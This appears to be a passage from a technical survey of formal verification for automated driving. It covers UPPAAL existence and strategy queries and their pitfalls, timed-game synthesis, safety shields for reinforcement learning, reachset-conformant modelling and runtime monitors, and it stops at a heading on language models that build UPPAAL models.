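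Gu and colleagues deliberately kept the scenarios small, placing each goal near the starting point and returning the model to its initial state after ten time units. A run that stays safe for ten units can then repeat forever, which satisfies `E[]`, so a positive answer covers only ten time units of driving.

Checking whether a safe path exists was 9 to 79 times faster than computing a safe strategy in six scenarios, but took more than twice as long in the other four.

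### Four checks before training

Gu's November paper arranges the checks in this order:

| Check | Query | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor accuracy | estimates how often a hybrid clock and its integer copy differ by more than a threshold | skip the remaining checks, because their answers may not hold for the real motion |
| Safe path | `E[] !collide() && !offroad()` | shorten the decision period, or change or add actions |
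| Safe path to the goal | `E<> !collide() && !offroad() && goal()` | the same, or extend the time limit |
| Safe strategy | `strategy safe = control: A[] !collide() && !offroad()` | change the ego vehicle's behaviour or shorten the decision period |

Gu also suggests extending the time limit when the safe-path query fails, but that can't help. A run that stays safe for 20 time units also stays safe for the first 10, so a longer limit only makes the query harder to satisfy.

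The order makes sense because a safe strategy must produce at least one safe run. If the safe-path query returns no, the more compute-intensive search for a strategy would fail too. A negative result from the goal query doesn't rule out a safe strategy, since keeping the car parked forever is safe but never reaches the goal.

In the left-turn scenario from the previous section, the safe-path and goal queries together took less than 3 seconds, while computing the strategy took about 30 seconds. But the check saves training time only when no safe path exists, and that scenario has a safe strategy, while the ten earlier ones all have a safe path. Showing that no safe path exists can take much longer, because the search has to cover the entire state space.

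### What satisfies the safe-path query

According to UPPAAL's documentation, `E[] p` is true if p holds in every state of some run that also meets at least one of these conditions:

- the run has infinitely many steps;
- it ends in a state where the model can wait forever with p still true;
- it ends in a state that has no outgoing transition.

A car that brakes and then stands still forever can satisfy the query, provided nothing hits it, so a yes answer means only that a collision is avoidable. A no answer is more informative because it means every run of the model ends in a collision or off the road. This could happen if the car starts 9 m from an obstacle, needs 10 m to stop and has no room to swerve.

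A modelling error can also produce a yes. If a mistyped guard freezes the model before the car reaches an obstacle, as in the braking-car example, the run ends in a state with no outgoing transition and counts as safe. The query `A[] not deadlock` reveals such errors.

A run with infinitely many steps can also last only a short time. In the lane-change model that Schwammberger checked, two cars could claim and withdraw the same lane endlessly without any time passing. Such a run would satisfy `E[] !collide()` even though neither car moves. Checking `A[] not deadlock` would not reveal the problem, because a transition is always available.

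UPPAAL can print the run that satisfies an existence query. If the run contains a loop, the simulator highlights the repeating steps in red. The engineer can then see whether the car keeps driving, stands still or is stuck because the model has frozen.

### What satisfies the goal query

`E<> p` is true if some sequence of delays and transitions leads from the initial state to a state where p holds, even if p is false in every earlier state. The goal query therefore requires the car to be on the road and clear of obstacles when it reaches the goal, but not on the way there.

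Suppose a parked vehicle blocks a one-lane road from 31 to 35 m, and the goal region starts at 50 m. The ego vehicle is 4.5 m long and drives at 10 m/s, with its front bumper starting at 20 m. The model updates its position every 0.5 s and uses no safety margin. If the ego vehicle drives straight on, its states include the following.

| Time | Front bumper | `collide()` | `goal()` | Has there been a collision? |
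|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | false | false | no |
| 1 s | 30 m | false | false | no |
| 1.5 s | 35 m | true | false | yes |
| 2 s | 40 m | false | false | yes |
| 3 s | 50 m | false | true | yes |

The last state satisfies the goal query, so UPPAAL returns yes, even though the car has driven through the parked vehicle. The safe-path query also returns yes, because the car can brake at 5 m/s² and stop at 30 m. The two queries therefore fail to detect that no safe route to the goal exists.

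A model could rule this out by recording collisions or by stopping after one. Gu's description of the templates mentions neither. It says that `collide()` judges whether a collision "ever happens", but the calculation Gu and colleagues describe uses only the current distance between the vehicles. The function also can't record a collision when the query calls it, because UPPAAL doesn't let query expressions change variables.

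As published, the goal query doesn't appear to exclude earlier collisions. Gu's scoring system for training provides further evidence of this. When a collision occurs, the system divides the safety score by a large number, such as 100, and stays in the same location, which suggests that the run continues.

This error makes only a "yes" answer less reliable. Any safe run to the goal would satisfy the published query, so a "no" answer still means that the model has no such run. If an engineer uses the query only to decide whether to start training, the worst result is wasted training time. The error is more serious if the engineer treats UPPAAL's printed run as a driving plan.

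### A flag that records collisions

The engineer needs to know whether some run stays safe until it reaches the goal. Many logics have an "until" operator for this, but the grammar in UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries* doesn't include one. A Boolean variable that stays true after a collision has the same effect:

```
bool crashed = false;

void record() {
    if (collide() || offroad())
        crashed = true;
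}
```

The model calls `record()` each time it has updated the vehicles' positions, and no edge sets `crashed` back to false during a drive. The goal query becomes

`E<> goal() && !crashed`

In the example with the parked vehicle, `crashed` becomes true at 1.5 s and is still true at the goal, so the new query correctly returns no.

The flag can also show whether the original query could have given a wrong answer. If `E<> crashed && !collide() && !offroad()` returns yes, some run continues past a collision or returns to the road after leaving it.

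The extra variable can at most double the number of discrete states. To avoid even this increase, the modeller can halt the whole model once `crashed` is true, so that the search explores nothing after a collision. The deadlock check then becomes `A[] deadlock imply crashed`, since the model freezes on purpose after a crash. Stopping only the ego vehicle would not make the original goal query reliable, because the other vehicle could drive away after a crash inside the goal region. `collide()` would then become false and the query would return yes.

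The timing of the call to `record()` matters too. UPPAAL evaluates a query in the initial state and after each complete transition, including transitions that take no time. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car with a gap of 8 m, both travel at 20 m/s, and their positions change every 0.5 s. If the model moves the ego vehicle first, it jumps 10 m and overlaps the other car by 2 m until that car moves. In this intermediate state `collide()` is true, even though the gap between the real cars never changes.

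Even when the ego vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², it moves almost 9.4 m in the first half-second, so every run has the false collision and the safe-path query returns no. The modeller can prevent this by updating all the vehicles in one transition. Alternatively, the modeller can call `record()` only after the last vehicle has moved and use `!crashed` in the safe-path query instead of `collide()` and `offroad()`.

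### Letting other traffic cooperate

The run that satisfies an existence query includes the choices of both the ego vehicle and the other drivers. UPPAAL can therefore satisfy the query with a run in which the other drivers' actions suit the ego vehicle.

Suppose the ego vehicle has started to cross a junction, can no longer stop in time and needs 3 s to clear it. Another car is 35 m from the ego vehicle's path and approaches at 10 m/s. The other car can keep its speed, or brake or accelerate at 2 m/s².

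| What the other car does | When it reaches the ego vehicle's path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| brakes | never, because it stops after 25 m | no collision |
| keeps its speed | after 3.5 s | no collision |
| accelerates | after about 2.7 s | collision |

The repaired goal query returns yes because the other car might brake. But the ego vehicle can't make it brake, and no strategy can guarantee safety. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) considers a similar junction, also with accelerations of 2 m/s² in either direction, but sets a stricter requirement. The ego vehicle must avoid a collision however the other car brakes or accelerates, even if information about that car arrives late.

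Gu's fourth check imposes this stricter requirement. Gu explains that if the existence queries return yes but no safe strategy exists, moving obstacles can force the ego vehicle off the path the queries found. Gu's description of that path as "absolutely safe" is therefore misleading when other vehicles can choose how to move.

In many CommonRoad scenarios the other drivers have no choices to make, because each moving obstacle follows a fixed trajectory. If the ego vehicle's controller makes all the choices in the model, it can repeat the safe run that UPPAAL found, so a safe path is also a safe strategy. This fits the results for the ten scenarios, all of which had both a safe path and a safe strategy. But the plan is safe only if the other drivers behave exactly as in the file. If the oncoming car arrives half a second earlier than its recorded trajectory, neither result applies.

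### Which answers apply to a real car

If an approximate model allows only motions the real car can make, then any safe path to the goal in the model is also possible for the car. If the model allows every motion the car can make and contains no safe path, then the car has no safe path either.

CommonUppRoad models guarantee neither condition, because their simplifications lead to errors in both directions:

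| Simplification | Possible error |
|---|---|
| few accelerations and turning rates to choose from | false no |
| long periods between decisions | false no |
| short time limit | false no to the goal query |
| wide safety margins around the vehicles | false no |
| collision checks only at sensor readings | false yes |
| braking distances that are too short because of approximate integration | false yes |
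| other vehicles that can brake harder than real ones | false yes |

The first version of CommonUppRoad had two turning rates, 0.1 in either direction, and could wrongly report that no safe path exists. The following example assumes that the rates are in radians per second. A car drives at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 9 m ahead. It can't stop in time, since braking takes 10 m, so it has to move 2 m sideways to miss the obstacle. At the permitted turning rate it moves only 0.4 m sideways over those 9 m, or about 0.5 m if it also brakes as hard as it can. Every run ends in a collision, so the safe-path query returns no. A real car that can turn at 0.5 radians per second would move 2.1 m sideways and miss the obstacle.

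The November templates reduce this problem by offering a finer choice of actions, but long decision periods can still cause a false "no" because the car may have to start turning when the controller isn't allowed to choose an action. Gu advises shortening the decision period or adding actions after a "no", which addresses both causes.

A negative answer is useful for Gu's immediate purpose even if it doesn't hold for a real car. A learning program that trains in the same model has the same actions and decision times, so it can't find a safe route if the model doesn't have one. The simulation follows the hybrid clocks rather than their integer copies, however, so a borderline case could still turn out differently. An engineer can reasonably cancel the training after a negative answer, but the answer doesn't show that a real car couldn't survive the same traffic situation.

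The time limit must be set with similar care. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, a test generator that produces CommonRoad scenarios with several automated vehicles. EVITA ensures that every vehicle starts on the road and has a solvable planning problem, and it sets generous time limits so that the deadline doesn't make a reasonable task impossible.

### Confirming a yes or a no

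A yes answer is easier to check than a no because only a yes comes with a run that the engineer can test. CommonRoad's drivability checker tests trajectories for collisions and for leaving the road. The engineer can also give the planned path to a reachability tool such as CORA, which covers the motion between samples and the car's deviations from the path. If the run fails the test, the yes was false.

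To obtain a reliable no, the engineer can start from a set that contains all possible motion and remove whatever the traffic rules out. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) does this for a car in a lane:

1. It computes all the positions and speeds that the car can reach without exceeding a maximum acceleration or deceleration.
2. It removes the space that other road users occupy, enlarged by the ego vehicle's length and a chosen minimum distance.
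3. It keeps what remains, called the drivable area, and repeats the calculation for the next time step. The method also follows possible moves into neighbouring lanes.

If the drivable area is empty at some time step, no motion within the acceleration limits keeps the chosen minimum distance from the other vehicles. Unlike CommonUppRoad's search, this calculation doesn't depend on a list of permitted actions. The result still depends on the predicted positions of the other vehicles, and a smaller minimum distance might leave some space free.

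*Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) describes an earlier method that uses the same idea to estimate how long a car has left to react. The method finds the first time step at which the reachable set is empty. This gives an upper bound on the time left, so the car may have to act sooner.

Robotics researchers have studied the same problem for stationary obstacles. A complete planner either finds a collision-free path or proves that none exists, but most practical planners don't guarantee this. *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (2024) explains that many planners that sample positions will find a path if one exists, given enough time, but can never show that there isn't one. If a planner that samples in a regular pattern finds nothing, either no path exists or the only paths lead through narrow passages. A search over a coarse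 set of driving actions has the same weakness, because it can miss a gap that a real car could steer through.

*An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) avoids part of this problem by treating the whole space as free at first. Its algorithm adds obstacle regions as it discovers them and checks whether they separate the start from the goal. If they do, it can stop without mapping the remaining obstacles, because more obstacles can't open a path. The algorithm works on a grid, so its proof that no path exists holds in the real space only if the grid preserves every gap the vehicle could fit through.

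## 2024 to 2026: computing strategies that stay safe whatever others do

A run that satisfies an existence query may depend on another driver braking at the right moment. To keep the ego vehicle safe whatever the other drivers do, an engineer needs a strategy, a rule that specifies which moves the controller may make in each state. UPPAAL computes strategies by treating traffic as a game.

### Timed games

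A timed game is a timed automaton whose edges are divided between two players, the controller and an opponent. In a driving model, the controller chooses the ego vehicle's actions, while the opponent chooses everyone else's and determines anything else the controller can't, such as how long the brakes take to engage. A strategy specifies, for each state, which of its edges the controller takes or that it waits. The strategy is safe if following it never leads to a forbidden state, whichever edges the opponent takes and whenever it takes them.

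Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist applied this idea to two cars in *Safe and Optimal Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015). They used UPPAAL Stratego to compute a controller instead of verifying one that people had designed.

In the study, a car called Ego follows a car called Front. Once a second, each car chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s², with Ego choosing first. The gap between them must stay above 5 m. Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, in *Guaranteed safe controller synthesis for switched systems using analytical solutions*, also limit both cars to 20 m/s forwards and 10 m/s backwards, and Ego's sensor to a range of 200 m. According to Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control*, a walkthrough of the study, the gap becomes too small in about 85% of 100-second drives if Ego chooses at random.

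### Working backwards from the collision

The basic method for finding a safe strategy starts from the states to avoid:

1. Put every state with a gap of 5 m or less into a set of losing states.
2. Add every state in which Front has a reply to each of Ego's choices that leads into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. In each remaining state, permit the choices after which no reply by Front leads into the set.

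Suppose Ego drives at 10 m/s and Front at 8 m/s. Ego's best choice is to brake, but if Front brakes too, the gap still shrinks by 2 m every second. For these two speeds, the method adds the following gaps:

| Round | Gaps added to the losing set |
|---|---|
| start | up to 5 m |
| 1 | 6 and 7 m |
| 2 | 8 and 9 m |
| 3 to 9 | two more per round, up to 23 m |
| 10 | 24 m |

A gap of 25 m never enters the set. If both cars keep braking, Front reaches its top reversing speed after 9 s and Ego a second later. By then the gap has shrunk to 6 m, and Front can't reduce it further.

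When both cars drive at 10 m/s, the finished strategy permits these choices:

| Gap | Permitted accelerations |
|---|---|
| 6 to 25 m | −2 m/s² |
| 26 to 47 m | −2 and 0 m/s² |
| 48 m or more | −2, 0 and 2 m/s² |

At 25 m, for instance, keeping the same speed is too risky. If Front brakes during the next second, the gap falls to 24 m with Ego at 10 m/s and Front at 8 m/s, which is a losing state.

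Although the model updates the gap only once a second, the strategy keeps the true gap at 5.5 m or more while Front is within sensor range. The speeds and accelerations make the gap a whole number of metres at every update, so there is no rounding error. The strategy keeps this value at 6 m or more, and between updates the gap can dip by at most 0.5 m, for example when Ego is 2 m/s faster than Front and brakes while Front accelerates.

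In this game both players move at fixed times. If the opponent can act at any moment, the method also has to check that the controller can safely wait until its next move. Cassez, David and colleagues do this with zones in *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games*. Their algorithm searches forwards from the initial state, like an ordinary reachability search, and passes information about winning states backwards as it finds them. A single zone can contain both winning and losing clock values, so the algorithm records which part of each zone is winning.

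To solve a safety game, the algorithm swaps the players' roles and searches for a strategy the opponent can use to force a collision. As in an ordinary safety check, it can stop early only if it finds such a strategy.

### The query and its guarantee

The query for a safe strategy in CommonUppRoad is

`strategy safe = control: A[] !collide() && !offroad()`

The word `control` makes it weaker than an ordinary safety query and stronger than a search for a single path:

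| Query | Ego vehicle's choices | Other vehicles' choices |
|---|---|---|
| `E[] p` | the search picks them | the search picks them |
| `control: A[] p` | the strategy restricts them | p must hold for all of them |
| `A[] p` | p must hold for all of them | p must hold for all of them |

In the two-car model, `A[] distance > 5` returns no because Ego could drive into Front. The corresponding `control` query succeeds because Ego can always avoid this.

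According to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, the resulting strategy is permissive (it may allow several moves in a state) and does not require progress. Ego could therefore satisfy it by falling further and further behind. To keep the gap small, the researchers used a learning algorithm to choose among the permitted moves, which reduced the average distance from 138 to 24.

Unlike the ordinary symbolic queries, `control` queries have an "until" operator. The query `control: A[ !collide() && !offroad() U goal() ]` looks for a strategy that reaches the goal and stays safe until then, so it doesn't need the flag that records collisions.

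A separate version of UPPAAL can model situations where only some of the other drivers cooperate. It treats each edge colour as a player. Given the query `<< green, blue >> [] safe`, it checks whether green and blue can together keep the system safe whatever the other players do. Green and blue could be two automated cars that coordinate with each other but not with human drivers.

### Exhaustive search and learning

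A safe strategy can serve as a shield for reinforcement learning. The learning program can then try only the moves the strategy permits, so it never causes a collision in the model, even during training. But the search for a shield is subject to state explosion.

In a second experiment with CommonUppRoad, Gu and colleagues took one of their ten traffic scenarios, moved the goal farther away and extended the time limit to match. The time needed to compute a safe strategy grew exponentially with the time limit, while the time needed to then learn an efficient route within that strategy grew only linearly.

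They also tried learning without a shield, which was faster than the exhaustive search but guaranteed neither safety nor arrival at the goal, so they used UPPAAL to check each learned strategy with two symbolic queries. If a strategy failed, they increased the number of training runs, called episodes, and started again. The learning times they report cover only the final, successful round, so learning could take longer than the exhaustive search once the failed rounds are included. But learning may be the only option when a model is too large to search.

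### What the shield saves

Gu's November 2024 paper compares training with and without a shield in the left-turn scenario. It also compares a plain reward function, which is a weighted sum of scores for the vehicle's safety, progress and comfort, with a reward automaton, in which the three scores are hybrid clocks. All three clocks normally rise at rate one. If the vehicle gets too close to an obstacle, the safety score falls and the other two stop rising, so the vehicle can't make up for dangerous driving by making fast progress.

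| Shield | Scoring | Time to compute the shield | Learning time | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | reward automaton | 34.8 s | 15.1 s | 20 |
| yes | reward function | 34.8 s | 16.0 s | 20 |
| no | reward automaton | none | 15.1 s | 20 |
| no | reward function | none | 310.8 s | 500 |

With the plain reward function, the shield reduced the number of episodes from 500 to 20 and the total time from 310.8 to 50.8 s. But the reward automaton also needed only 20 episodes without a shield, so the saving isn't due to the shield alone. With the reward automaton, adding a shield more than tripled the total time.

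These figures come from a single scenario. Gu also chose the reward function's weights after watching how the automaton behaved and checking it with symbolic queries, so a reward function designed without this help might have performed worse.

The main benefit of a shield is a guarantee that no scoring system provides. Gu gives the example of an obstacle that permanently blocks the only road to the goal. If the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision, the program may learn to crash into it. A shield rules this out in the integer model, though rounding and sampling errors can still make the real motion unsafe.

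### Shields with guaranteed bounds

Goorden and colleagues extend the guarantee to continuous motion by storing two integers for each quantity, a lower bound rounded down and an upper bound rounded up. They also compute the lowest and highest values it can take between updates. A strategy that is safe for every value within these bounds is also safe for the real motion, as long as the differential equations are correct.

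The method needs an exact formula for the motion. It also assumes that larger starting values lead to larger later values, so checking the extreme starting values is enough. A turning car breaks this assumption. If its heading can be anywhere from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right of the road, it gets furthest along the road when pointing straight along it, which is neither extreme.

Memory is the other obstacle. Goorden and colleagues needed a server with 100 GB of memory even for the two-car game. They also computed controllers for a stormwater pond, where planning 5 hours ahead took 2 minutes and 4.6 GB on a laptop, but planning 6 hours ahead failed even with 200 GB.

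### Shields from sampled simulations

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, gave up the strict guarantee in order to handle more general motion. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the range of every variable into equal intervals, which splits the state space into box-shaped cells.
2. In each cell, choose evenly spaced sample states, with n values per variable.
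3. For each sample and each action, simulate the motion until the controller's next decision and record which cell the system ends up in.
4. Discard the cells that contain unsafe states. Then discard every cell in which each action can lead to a discarded cell, and repeat until nothing changes.
5. In the remaining cells, permit the actions that never lead to a discarded cell.

Steps 4 and 5 solve the same kind of game as before, with the opponent choosing among the cells that an action can lead to. If step 3 found all of these cells, the resulting shield would be safe for the original system. But finding them all means solving a reachability problem for a hybrid automaton, which is undecidable in general. Simulation finds only some of the cells, so the opponent in the computed game has too few moves.

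Suppose a cell covers ego-vehicle speeds from 10 to 14 m/s, and another car is about to cross the road ahead. At 14 m/s the ego vehicle passes in front of the other car, at 10 m/s it passes behind, and at 12 m/s the two collide. With two samples per variable, the method tests only 10 and 14 m/s, so it could permit the ego vehicle to keep its speed. A third sample at 12 m/s would reveal the collision.

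The method also checks only the final state of each simulation, so the model has to record any collision that happens between two decisions.

Large cells cause the opposite error: they make the shield too cautious, because the opponent may choose any outcome possible from anywhere in a cell, even one that isn't possible from the vehicle's exact state. Brorholt and colleagues applied their method to the two-car problem. With intervals of width 1 (about 190,000 cells) and two samples per variable, the method classed the initial state as unsafe. With intervals of width 0.5 (about 1.5 million cells), it produced a shield in 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the number of samples.

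JuliaReach encloses all possible motion. Computing a shield with it took 41 hours on a model of a bouncing ball that a player must keep in the air, compared with 19 minutes for the sampling method with four samples per variable. The JuliaReach shield is safe by construction, while the sampling method's shield has only passed tests.

### Measuring the remaining failures

Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield by letting a controller choose at random among the permitted actions for a million simulated runs. They used a random controller because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger without the shield, and so would rarely test it. For the bouncing ball, a shield computed with two samples per variable and intervals of width 0.02 allowed an unsafe run. They found no unsafe runs with four or more samples.

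None of the final two-car shields failed either. With 99% confidence, the probability of failure per run is therefore below 1 in 200,000.

This result covers less than a `control` query's guarantee, because the other car, Front, follows the model's probabilities in these simulations and doesn't try to cause a collision. A safe strategy should protect Ego even if Front brakes from 20 m/s forwards to 10 m/s backwards, which takes 15 seconds. If Front picks one of its three accelerations at random each second, it brakes 15 times in a row only about once in 14 million attempts.

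In the two-car problem, a controller trained under the shield had a 39% lower cost than one that trained without it and was shielded only afterwards. The second controller had learned to rely on actions that the shield then blocked. Training with penalties instead of a shield reduced safety violations but didn't reliably eliminate them.

### UPPAAL Coshy

UPPAAL's changelog lists a prototype of Coshy, which builds the sampling method into UPPAAL, under 4 July 2025. The engineer writes `acontrol` instead of `control` and states how finely to divide each variable. For the two cars, the query could be

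`strategy shield = acontrol: A[] dist > 5 { vEgo[-10.0,20.0]:60, vFront[-10.0,20.0]:60, dist[0.0,200.0]:400 }`

This produces 60 × 60 × 400 = 1.44 million cells. With three samples per variable, the tool starts simulations from 27 states in each cell for every action. Adding Ego's heading and sideways position, with 60 intervals each, would give about 5.2 billion cells with 243 samples per cell.

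Leaving a variable out of the list makes the search faster but can make the shield invalid. The tool sets any omitted variable to its initial value in each sample. If the engineer left out Front's speed, the tool would start every simulation with Front at the same speed, and the shield might fail at other speeds.

Coshy accepts almost any UPPAAL model, including models with nonlinear motion, random events and irregular decision times. But it covers random outcomes less thoroughly than the 2023 method, which could sample them systematically, because it lets the simulator draw them and repeats each simulation m times. If another car brakes suddenly in 1% of the simulated periods, 20 repeats from one sampled state have an 82% chance of including no sudden braking, although simulations from other states in the same cell may still include it.

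Brorholt and colleagues tested Coshy on the bouncing ball, a voltage converter, a random walk and a water tank, but not on a vehicle. They found no unsafe run in 10,000 simulations of each model, which puts the failure probability below 0.053% with 99% confidence. They describe the shields as at least 99.47% safe, but this limit corresponds to 99.947%. The limit is about 100 times higher than the one from a million runs and still allows one failure in about 1,900 runs.

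A list of permitted actions for more than a million cells is also too large for many on-board computers. Coshy includes a program that merges neighbouring cells that permit the same actions, without changing the shield's decisions. It reduced the bouncing-ball shield from 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) proposes choosing variables that make the grid smaller from the start. When Brorholt and colleagues replaced the ball's height with its mechanical energy, they needed 1,300 cells, and the computation took 5 s instead of 218 s. For the two cars, a suitable variable could be the gap that would remain if both braked as long as possible. The boundary between safe and losing states would then be at 5 m whenever Ego is the faster car, whatever the exact speeds.

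Even a correct shield may let a vehicle drive fast towards an obstacle and turn away at the last moment. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) addresses this with shields of increasing order, which also take derivatives into account. In its simulations, the vehicle tended to avoid high speeds and sharp turns more as the order of the shield increased.

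## Up to 2026: whether the model matches the vehicle

A shield or a safety proof protects a real car only if the car and its surroundings behave as the model allows. The braking-car model, for example, gives a stopping distance of 18 m from 10 m/s. If one of its assumptions is wrong, the car needs more room:

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| everything as modelled | 18 m |
| the road is wet and the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 20.5 m |
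| the sensors miss the obstacle at the first sample and detect it at the next | 23 m |
| the obstacle is a cyclist riding towards the car at 5 m/s | 32 m |

UPPAAL returns the same verdict in all four situations, because the model has no wet roads, missed detections or cyclists.

A query can also hold vacuously, meaning that the situation it covers never occurs in the model. `A[] p imply q` is true if p never becomes true, so a query about braking for pedestrians holds in a model without pedestrians.

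### Comparing the model with recordings

Engineers can test a model's dynamics against measurements. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every time step and in every test case, its reachable set contains every output the real system can produce. Such a model over-approximates the system, so its safety results carry over to the system. But nobody can compute the reachable set of a real brake, so engineers use recordings. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that they can check conformance for the recorded samples but can't prove it in general.

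Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, build such a model in three steps:

1. Start with an ordinary model that predicts a single course of events.
2. Add uncertain quantities to its equations, such as an error in the brake pressure.
3. Find bounds on these quantities that keep the reachable sets as small as possible while enclosing every recording.

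They tried this on a car brake on a test bench. In each of eight tests, the brake slowed a rotating mass from the equivalent of 100 km/h. The pressure command was always the same, but the temperature varied and the surfaces were dry, wet or corroded. A model calibrated on six of the tests also enclosed the measurements from the other two.

The method comes with a statistical guarantee. On average, the probability that the model encloses a new test is at least

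1 − p/(n + 1),

where p is the number of bounds and n the number of tests used to find them. The brake model has six bounds, so six tests guarantee only about 14%. A guarantee of 99% would take 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that practical use would require many more tests than they ran. New tests must also come from the same range of conditions as the old ones. Since all eight tests used one pressure command, they provide no guarantee for a gentler stop.

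A software change can invalidate the model. When Lützow and colleagues doubled one setting of the pressure controller, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed between 0.2 and 0.4 s into the recording. Faster braking may not be dangerous in itself, but a proof based on the old model no longer applied to the brake. They widened the model's bounds to include the new recording without repeating the earlier tests, but one recording is not enough for a statistical guarantee about the changed brake.

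Large systems can also be tested in parts. Lützow and colleagues prove that conformant models of separate parts, such as the hydraulics and the brake disc, form a conformant model when connected in the same way as the real parts. The combined model is usually more conservative than one calibrated on the complete system. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) extends conformance to hybrid automata, with separate uncertainties for each location and each transition.

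Reachset conformance doesn't guarantee that every property of the model also holds on the road. Suppose some cars in a model always stay in the left lane and the rest always stay in the right. The model's reachable set contains both lanes at every moment, so a recording of a car that changes lanes lies inside it. But no run of the model includes a lane change, so the property "no car ever changes lanes" holds for the model and fails on the road.

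Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, therefore compare three relations:

| Relation | What the model must include | What carries over to the real system |
|---|---|---|
| reachset conformance | every possible output at each moment | safety properties of the outputs |
| trace conformance | every possible sequence of outputs | also properties of the order of events |
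| simulation conformance | every possible sequence of outputs and internal states | also properties of the internal states |

For a collision query, reachset conformance is enough if each output contains the positions of both vehicles.

### Monitoring the match during the drive

Recordings can't cover every road surface or sensor fault, so some systems also check the model's assumptions while the vehicle drives. The ModelPlex method derives such checks, called monitors, from a hybrid model and proves that the model's safety result applies to the real system as long as the checks succeed. If one fails, a simple fallback controller takes over.

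*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains which failures a fallback can correct. The monitor can block an unsafe command from the controller before it reaches the brakes or steering. But when the vehicle itself departs from the model, the monitor can only detect this from its physical effects, which the fallback can't undo.

The braking car on a wet road shows the difference. Suppose it is travelling at 10 m/s and has 11 m left when the brakes engage. The model predicts that it will stop after 10 m and that its speed will be 7.5 m/s after half a second. On the wet road its speed is then 8 m/s, so the monitor detects the mismatch. But the car now has 6.5 m left and needs 8 m to stop. It is already braking as hard as it can, so steering around the obstacle is the only fallback that could prevent a collision.

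ModelPlex conditions use exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the monitor rounds them. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the tool VeriPhy solves this problem by producing executable controllers from verified models, with a proof that the translation preserves safety.

Faulty perception needs a different fallback, because a controller that relies on the faulty sensors can't bring the vehicle to safety. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the controller prepares a fallback plan that uses only separate measurements. If a monitor detects that the estimated state is too far from the true one, the system follows this plan to a set of states in which it can remain safe. The guarantee holds only if the monitor detects every perception fault.

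Another kind of monitor checks single actions in advance, much as Althoff and Dolan's method checks whole plans. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes the reachable set of each proposed control action for a simulated car on a racetrack. The monitor labels the action safe if the set touches neither an obstacle nor a wall. This prediction depends on the car's model, so it can be wrong on a surface with less grip than the model assumes.

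Researchers have checked models of robots much more often than they have monitored the robots as they run. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, surveyed 181 papers and found model checking in 130 and run-time verification in 24, although run-time verification has become more common since 2013. Only 12 papers described the system with differential equations, while 117 used states and transitions.

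### Models generated from robot software

A model can also differ from the vehicle's software because an engineer translated the program incorrectly. Generating the model from the software avoids some of these errors. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots that use ROS 2, a widely used framework through which a robot's programs exchange messages. The tool reads the robot's behaviour tree, the structure that selects its next action, directly from the file the robot uses.

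Engineers still have to write the rest by hand, as state machines for the robot's own programs, its custom actions and its surroundings. AS2FM then translates everything into a model for statistical checking, because Henkel and colleagues consider exhaustive search impractical for complete robots.

Henkel and colleagues tested the tool on an assembly robot that may drop a block. The robot had to either complete the move or start a recovery in time, and the estimated probability that it would do so was only 0.499. The behaviour tree checked for a fallen block before the move but not during it, and in the model the block fell in half of all moves. After they replaced one node so that the tree kept checking, the estimate rose to 1. With their settings, the robot could still fail in up to about 1 in 100 runs. The estimate also depends on the hand-written model of how the block falls.

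### Contracts for digital twins

Naeem and Seceleanu (2025), in *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins*, check a digital twin whose internal workings are unknown. A digital twin is a model that uses data from a real system to follow its current state. Theirs is a neural network that imitates a boiler. They wrote contracts that each pair an assumption about the situation with a guarantee about the twin's output. For instance, if there is enough water, the twin must not raise the water alarm or switch off the burner.

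They ran the twin on selected inputs, passed the results to UPPAAL and found three breaches. In one, noise in the alarm signal switched off the burner although the boiler had enough water. UPPAAL checks only the results it receives, so a positive verdict doesn't cover inputs they didn't simulate. The contracts also compare the twin with what engineers expect of a boiler, which may differ from how the real boiler behaves.

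One of their queries shows how easily an error can enter the property itself. In simplified notation, it asks whether a breach is possible:

`E<> enough_water imply (alarm || burner_off)`

An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so the query returns yes if the water is low in some state, even when the twin never breaks the contract. The correct query would be `E<> enough_water && (alarm || burner_off)`.

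Another contract has the opposite problem. It requires that the boiler's temperature not rise while the burner cools. Naeem and Seceleanu report a breach in which the temperature stayed the same, which the written contract allows. Their automaton has separate locations for stable and falling temperatures, so checking that the boiler is in the falling location is stricter than the contract.

### A language model that builds UPPAAL models

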